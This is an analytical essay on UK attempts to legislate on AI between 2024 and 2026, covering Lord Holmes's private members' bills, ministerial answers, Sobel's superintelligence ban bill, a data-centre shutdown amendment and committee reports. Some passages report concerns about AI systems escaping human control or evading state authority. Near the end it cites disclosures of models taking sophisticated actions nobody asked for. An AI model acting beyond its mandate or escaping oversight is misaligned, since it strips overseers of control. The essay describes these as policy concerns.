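The Lords passed the bill and sent it to the Commons on 10 May, but it never had a first reading there. Under the standing order reproduced in UK Parliament's *Bills brought from the Lords*, a bill from the Lords gets its Commons first reading when an MP tells the clerks they will take charge of it, and the House then has it printed. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023), last updated on 29 May 2024, still lists the bill as in the Lords, with no Commons print. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* also marks the Commons stages as not yet reached.

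Sunak called a general election on 22 May. Parliament prorogued two days later and the bill fell. Holmes wrote in *Proposed AI Bill scuppered by general election* that it had been "teed up" for the Commons, and Vixio's *UK Payments Bills Upended By Snap Election Will Be Back, Lawmaker Says* quotes him telling a conference that it was "all set to start" there. Both phrases are consistent with a bill that no MP had yet taken up.

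The bill already had little chance of becoming law when the election ended it. In the Commons, it would have joined the back of the queue for Friday debates, with the government against it. Five private members' bills became law on the last day of the session after going through Lords committee stage and third reading that same day, but they had already passed the Commons.

### How much support the debate measured

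Sixteen backbench speeches are a small and unusual sample of a House with roughly 800 members. Peers choose whether to speak in these debates, and those who come in on a Friday morning to discuss AI tend to care about it already. Some also had a particular interest. Lord Freyberg belonged to DACS, whose survey he quoted, and Lord Fairfax declared an investment in a fund that invests in AI companies. Peers who thought the bill unnecessary could stay away, knowing that the minister would oppose it.

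There was also no vote, so the party whips had nothing to enforce. Labour could praise the bill's principles without deciding whether to spend money on an Authority or impose duties on every business that uses AI. Conservatives who supported Lord Holmes did not have to vote against their government.

The eleven favourable speeches differed on what the law should do. Lord Thomas wanted simple rules and no regulatory empire, Lord Fairfax wanted a powerful regulator for dangerous models, and Lord Freyberg was mainly concerned with artists. Lord Holmes could fairly claim wide support in the chamber for acting on AI, but he had much less evidence of support for the AI Authority at the centre of his bill.

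A Commons select committee that had spent longer on the subject was more cautious. According to WiredGov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*, the committee's final report on AI governance, published as the parliament ended, supported leaving AI to each sector's regulator. But the committee thought the next government should be ready to legislate if it found gaps in the regulators' powers. That is closer to Lord Young's position, and even to the minister's, than to Lord Holmes's.

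Separate votes on the bill's main proposals would have been a better test of support. Baroness Kidron's suggestion about the data bill offered a way to hold them. Peers could have tabled one amendment requiring the government to publish a gap analysis, another creating the AI Authority, and a third requiring developers to keep records of their training data. Lord Young would presumably have voted for the first, and Baroness Stowell against the second. The whips would have had to tell their members how to vote, and the division lists would have shown how many peers followed those instructions.

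Whipped votes are also imperfect evidence of support, because an opposition party may vote for a measure it would not enact in government. So a sponsor would also want the front bench most likely to form the next government to say which clauses it would adopt, in which bill and by when. Baroness Owen got that kind of answer from a minister later in 2024. Labour gave Lord Holmes no such commitment in either of his debates.

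## Following up after a bill falls, 2024 to 2026

Labour won the general election of July 2024, six weeks after Lord Holmes's first bill fell. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech of 17 July, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. By December 2026 it had not introduced an AI bill.

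Lord Holmes's bill covered AI in general, while Labour had promised a law only for the few companies that build the most powerful models and meant to leave the rest to existing regulators. Even if ministers had kept that promise promptly, the law would not have helped the rejected job applicant whom Lord Holmes kept describing.

### A second bill without a debate

Lord Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025. The text was apparently unchanged, since he still directs readers to the 2023 version in his later briefings. "I thought it was urgent then, it is even more urgent now," he told the Press Association, in a report LBC published as *Government urged to bring forward AI regulations which put 'humans at heart'* (2025). He complained that, after the manifesto and the King's Speech, "all has gone quiet". In February the UK had declined to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit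 in Paris, and ministers had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which would no longer work on bias. A government spokesperson replied that ministers were still committed to legislation and would launch a public consultation "in due course".

The second bill got no further answer because it never had a second reading. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no stage after the first reading. Lord Holmes had introduced the bill more than seven months into the session, long after the ballot, and he still needed the whips to agree a date. It fell when the session ended on 29 April 2026, almost fourteen months after he introduced it. It is unclear whether he has introduced a third version in the 2026–27 session.

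The bill did not attract much public support either. The petition Asplen-Taylor (2026), *Government to support the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* opened in March 2026 and had 32 signatures by June, far short of the 10,000 needed for a government response. It was due to stay open until September, months after the bill had fallen.

### Asking ministers for a date

Lord Holmes got more from oral questions. A peer who secures one doesn't need a Friday sitting, and a minister has to answer in the chamber and then take a follow-up. He asked about AI legislation repeatedly, and the answers in Parallel Parliament (2025), Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) show unusually clearly how the government's commitment to it weakened.

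| Date | What the minister told Lord Holmes |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | The government was developing proposals for the most powerful systems |
| 29 April 2025 | It would launch a consultation "later this year" |
| 5 June 2025 | It hoped to launch one before the end of the year |
| 21 July 2025 | It was preparing one and would update Parliament "in due course" |
| 3 September 2025 | The consultation would not appear in September, and the minister could say no more |
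| 17 November 2025 | The minister could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill" |
| 16 July 2026 | The government would look for gaps in the law and "act if we need to" |

Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, gave the first five answers, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the sixth. The transcript of the last exchange omits the speakers' names, but the questioner declared the same interests as Lord Holmes and made his usual request for clarity, consistency and coherence.

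Other answers were similar. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, wrote that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 3 February Lord Leong, who in opposition had promised urgent binding regulation, answered a Lords question on superintelligence. He stressed work with other countries, and the government's position was that it would legislate where necessary (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

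The questions were less effective at getting ministers to discuss the bill's contents. On 21 July 2025 Lord Holmes asked how the government would keep its rules consistent if each regulator dealt with AI separately, and what would happen in recruitment, which has no regulator. Lord Vallance pointed to the forum in which digital regulators work together and to the Regulatory Innovation Office. He accepted that some aspects of AI "need to be looked at across AI generally" and gave that as a reason for the consultation. On recruitment he mentioned work on AI's "impact on jobs" but did not say where a rejected applicant could complain.

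The consultation would probably not have helped much. In evidence dated 29 October 2025 and published by UK Parliament, a witness told a committee that the government had described the planned bill as about "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, a briefing of 3 February 2026, Holmes used the government's own statements to argue for a general AI law. He listed four areas in which ministers had indicated that they might need targeted laws: frontier AI (the most advanced models), copyright, chatbots, and the "AI growth lab", a scheme for supervised trials of AI products. One general law, he argued, would be more coherent than four separate ones. He also cited an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. The survey is reasonable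 evidence that people want somebody to regulate AI, but respondents may well have had in mind a stronger regulator than his AI Authority.

### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, Alex Sobel (2025), the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, started from the promise Labour had made. He blamed "competing priorities" for the delay and called for a law to steer companies away from uncontrollable superintelligence.

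Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which guaranteed him a speech but no reply from a minister. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill was drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence as a risk of human extinction. Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that one built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

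ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* may differ in places from the text Sobel presented. It defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage the UK's security because it can disable, evade or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system that far surpassed every human mathematician but posed no such threat would fall outside the definition.

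The draft's main provisions are:

- Developing superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, becomes a crime, as does deploying or operating it. Individuals could face life imprisonment. Companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.
- Ministers must require developers to take precautions against improving four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.
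- Automated AI research becomes a crime when AI systems shape the work and no person has approved each main stage in advance.
- Ministers may designate suppliers of computing power, who must record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as they know, why.
- The government must work towards an international ban.

The four skills give the bill a much wider reach than its title suggests. Work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of them counts as facilitating superintelligence, which is itself an offence. A company that trained a model to find and exploit software flaws would risk prosecution even if it planned to fix them, because an intention to produce benefits is no defence. Supporters would reply that the bill is meant to reach this far, because a ban that applied only once a superintelligence existed would come too late. But an MP who supports a ban on superintelligence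 may not want to criminalise improvements in today's systems.

Lord Holmes's bill left offences to later regulations, while ControlAI's published draft sets out the main ones itself. That makes the proposal easier to judge, but it also gives opponents more to attack. The draft has some faulty cross-references. For example, clause 20 sets the penalty for an offence "under section 13(7)", but the offence is in 13(9).

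The government rejected the bill on the day of Sobel's speech. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers did not consider the bill the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures on national security. Sobel therefore got a public position from the government without a debate, but no minister had to answer MPs' questions about it.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The MPs and peers came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among others.

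This is better evidence of support than praise in a debate, because the signatories endorsed a specific bill. But they made up about one in twenty members of the two Houses, and ControlAI, which had drafted the bill, also published the letter. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel mentioned a larger coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who had supported ControlAI's call for "binding regulations on the most powerful AI". That wording is looser, and a member could support it without wanting a ban. The letter also did not show that Sobel could find the 100 MPs needed for a closure motion, since some of the 70 signatories were peers.

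The Commons set second reading for Friday 13 November. The outcome is unclear, but the bill would have been behind the ballot bills in the queue, so MPs probably never reached it. A government whip could then have blocked it with a single objection.

### Using a government bill instead

Sobel had already tried another route, working with ControlAI to propose an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on the security of computer networks and essential services. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment would have let the Secretary of State order data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. It also contained a definition of superintelligence, which ControlAI hoped would be the first in any law. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment.

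The amendment asked for much less than the later bill. It proposed an emergency power for ministers and did not criminalise any research. Because ministers wanted the cyber bill to pass and had to find time for it, an amendment to it had a chance of reaching a minister, and possibly a vote, that a Ten Minute Rule bill would not get. Neither is guaranteed, because the chair selects which amendments MPs debate at the later stages. It is unclear whether this amendment came to a vote.

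Lord Holmes used the same method in the Lords. He complained that AI was "utterly absent" from the Data (Use and Access) Bill, the government bill that Baroness Owen used for her deepfake offences. He moved an amendment that would have made ministers review whether large language models should meet minimum data standards before companies could sell them in the UK. A minister had to respond to the amendment, but no minister ever had to respond to the second Holmes bill.

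In October 2026 the government added its own AI clause to the cyber bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause appeared around 12 October, when Narayan, whom Burnham had promoted to AI minister with a seat at Cabinet, gave a speech. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that he called frontier AI a question of national security and "democratic power".

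However, ministers had not settled on a general policy. A few days before the speech, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a UK AI law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. That argument is hard to reconcile with the October clause, since a company unwilling to accept British rules might also object to British inspectors.

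### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which the Joint Committee on Human Rights published on 14 September 2026, came closest to Lord Holmes's call for legislation. It called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Much like Lord Holmes, the committee argued that many regulators deal with some of the harms, nobody coordinates them, and people have no redress for harms that no regulator covers. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, had started its inquiry in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions.

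The remedies differ more, as a comparison with his bill and with government policy shows.

| Subject | Lord Holmes's bill | Government policy in 2025 and 2026 | Joint Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees AI | An AI Authority that coordinates regulators but has no express power over them | Existing regulators, working together through a forum | One statutory regulator that can punish breaches and withdraw systems from the market |
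| Duties on business | An AI officer in every business that uses AI | Rules that depend on how each sector uses AI | Due diligence throughout the supply chain, graded by role and risk |
| Openness | Records of training data, and labels for customers | No commitment to a legal duty on training data | Disclosure when AI significantly affects people, and an explanation of its purpose |
| The most powerful models | No special rules | Powers to inspect and test, proposed in October 2026 | A ban on systems that risk very serious harm, including by escaping human control |

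The last row matters for judging Sobel's support because he now chairs the committee. According to Rijo, the committee's proposed ban covers artificial superintelligence and even artificial general intelligence, where these risk "widespread and very serious harm". Sobel was an ordinary member in February 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), a transcript of one evidence session, shows Lord Alton of Liverpool in the chair. Lord Alton also chaired the meeting on 9 September at which the committee agreed its report, the day after Sobel introduced his bill. Ten members attended, so the ban was not Sobel's proposal alone, but a campaigner who counted the bill and the report as separate signs of support would be counting Sobel twice.

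The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is more independent evidence, because Sobel does not sit on that committee. The gaps identified in its report of 18 November include the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems. They do not include the lack of a ban on superintelligence, so the report supports the idea behind Sobel's amendment more than it supports his bill.

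The government had two months, until 14 November, to answer the Joint Committee. On 1 December, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that the response had not appeared. A select committee cannot make ministers reply, though it can embarrass a government that misses this deadline.

### How much influence can be traced

The clearest proof of influence is a minister's acknowledgement, such as the government's statement that its deepfake amendments would follow Baroness Owen's approach. No equally direct acknowledgement has emerged for Lord Holmes or Sobel. Lord Vallance told Lord Holmes that he had enjoyed reading his 2025 report "very much", but in the same answer restated the policy it criticised.

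At least one of the 70 or more submissions to the Joint Committee's inquiry cited the Holmes bill. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26 Alert Sample* shows the citation in written evidence from a group called Human Rights Solidarity. The summary and introduction of the committee's report do not mention the bill, and a citation elsewhere in the report would show only that the committee knew about it.

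The committee had many other reasons to want a regulator. In November 2025, Computer Weekly reported, it heard that the government's deregulatory approach would fail to deal with AI's harms to human rights. The committee suggested the EU's AI Act as a starting point for the duties on companies, and wanted its bill to put a Council of Europe convention on AI into British law. The similarity between its regulator and the AI Authority therefore does not show that one led to the other, and the similarity is loose, since the committee wanted a body with far more power.

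Peers most clearly helped to move the government on copyright. In July 2026 a minister admitted that the government's earlier proposals "did not command the support" of the creative industries, technology companies or "indeed of noble Lords". In a debate on 30 January 2025, Lord Holmes, one of those peers, had attacked the plan to make creators opt out of AI training. But his bill deserves little of the credit, because Clause 5 would also have let ministers accept an opt-out as consent. The AI growth lab resembles the sandboxes in Clause 3 of his bill, but British financial regulators were running sandboxes years before he wrote it.

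The documented effect of Sobel's bill is the government's statement of 8 September, which the bill prompted directly. The October clause came after his amendment and went into the same government bill, but that sequence does not show that his amendment led to the clause. The clause provides for inspection and testing, while he had asked for a power to shut down data centres. Ministers also had other reasons to act that summer. Pinsent Masons notes that AI companies and the government's own AI Security Institute had disclosed cases of models taking sophisticated actions that nobody had asked for, and that financial regulators around the world had issued warnings. Sobel may have made the cyber bill look like the natural place for an AI power, but showing that would take evidence from inside the government.
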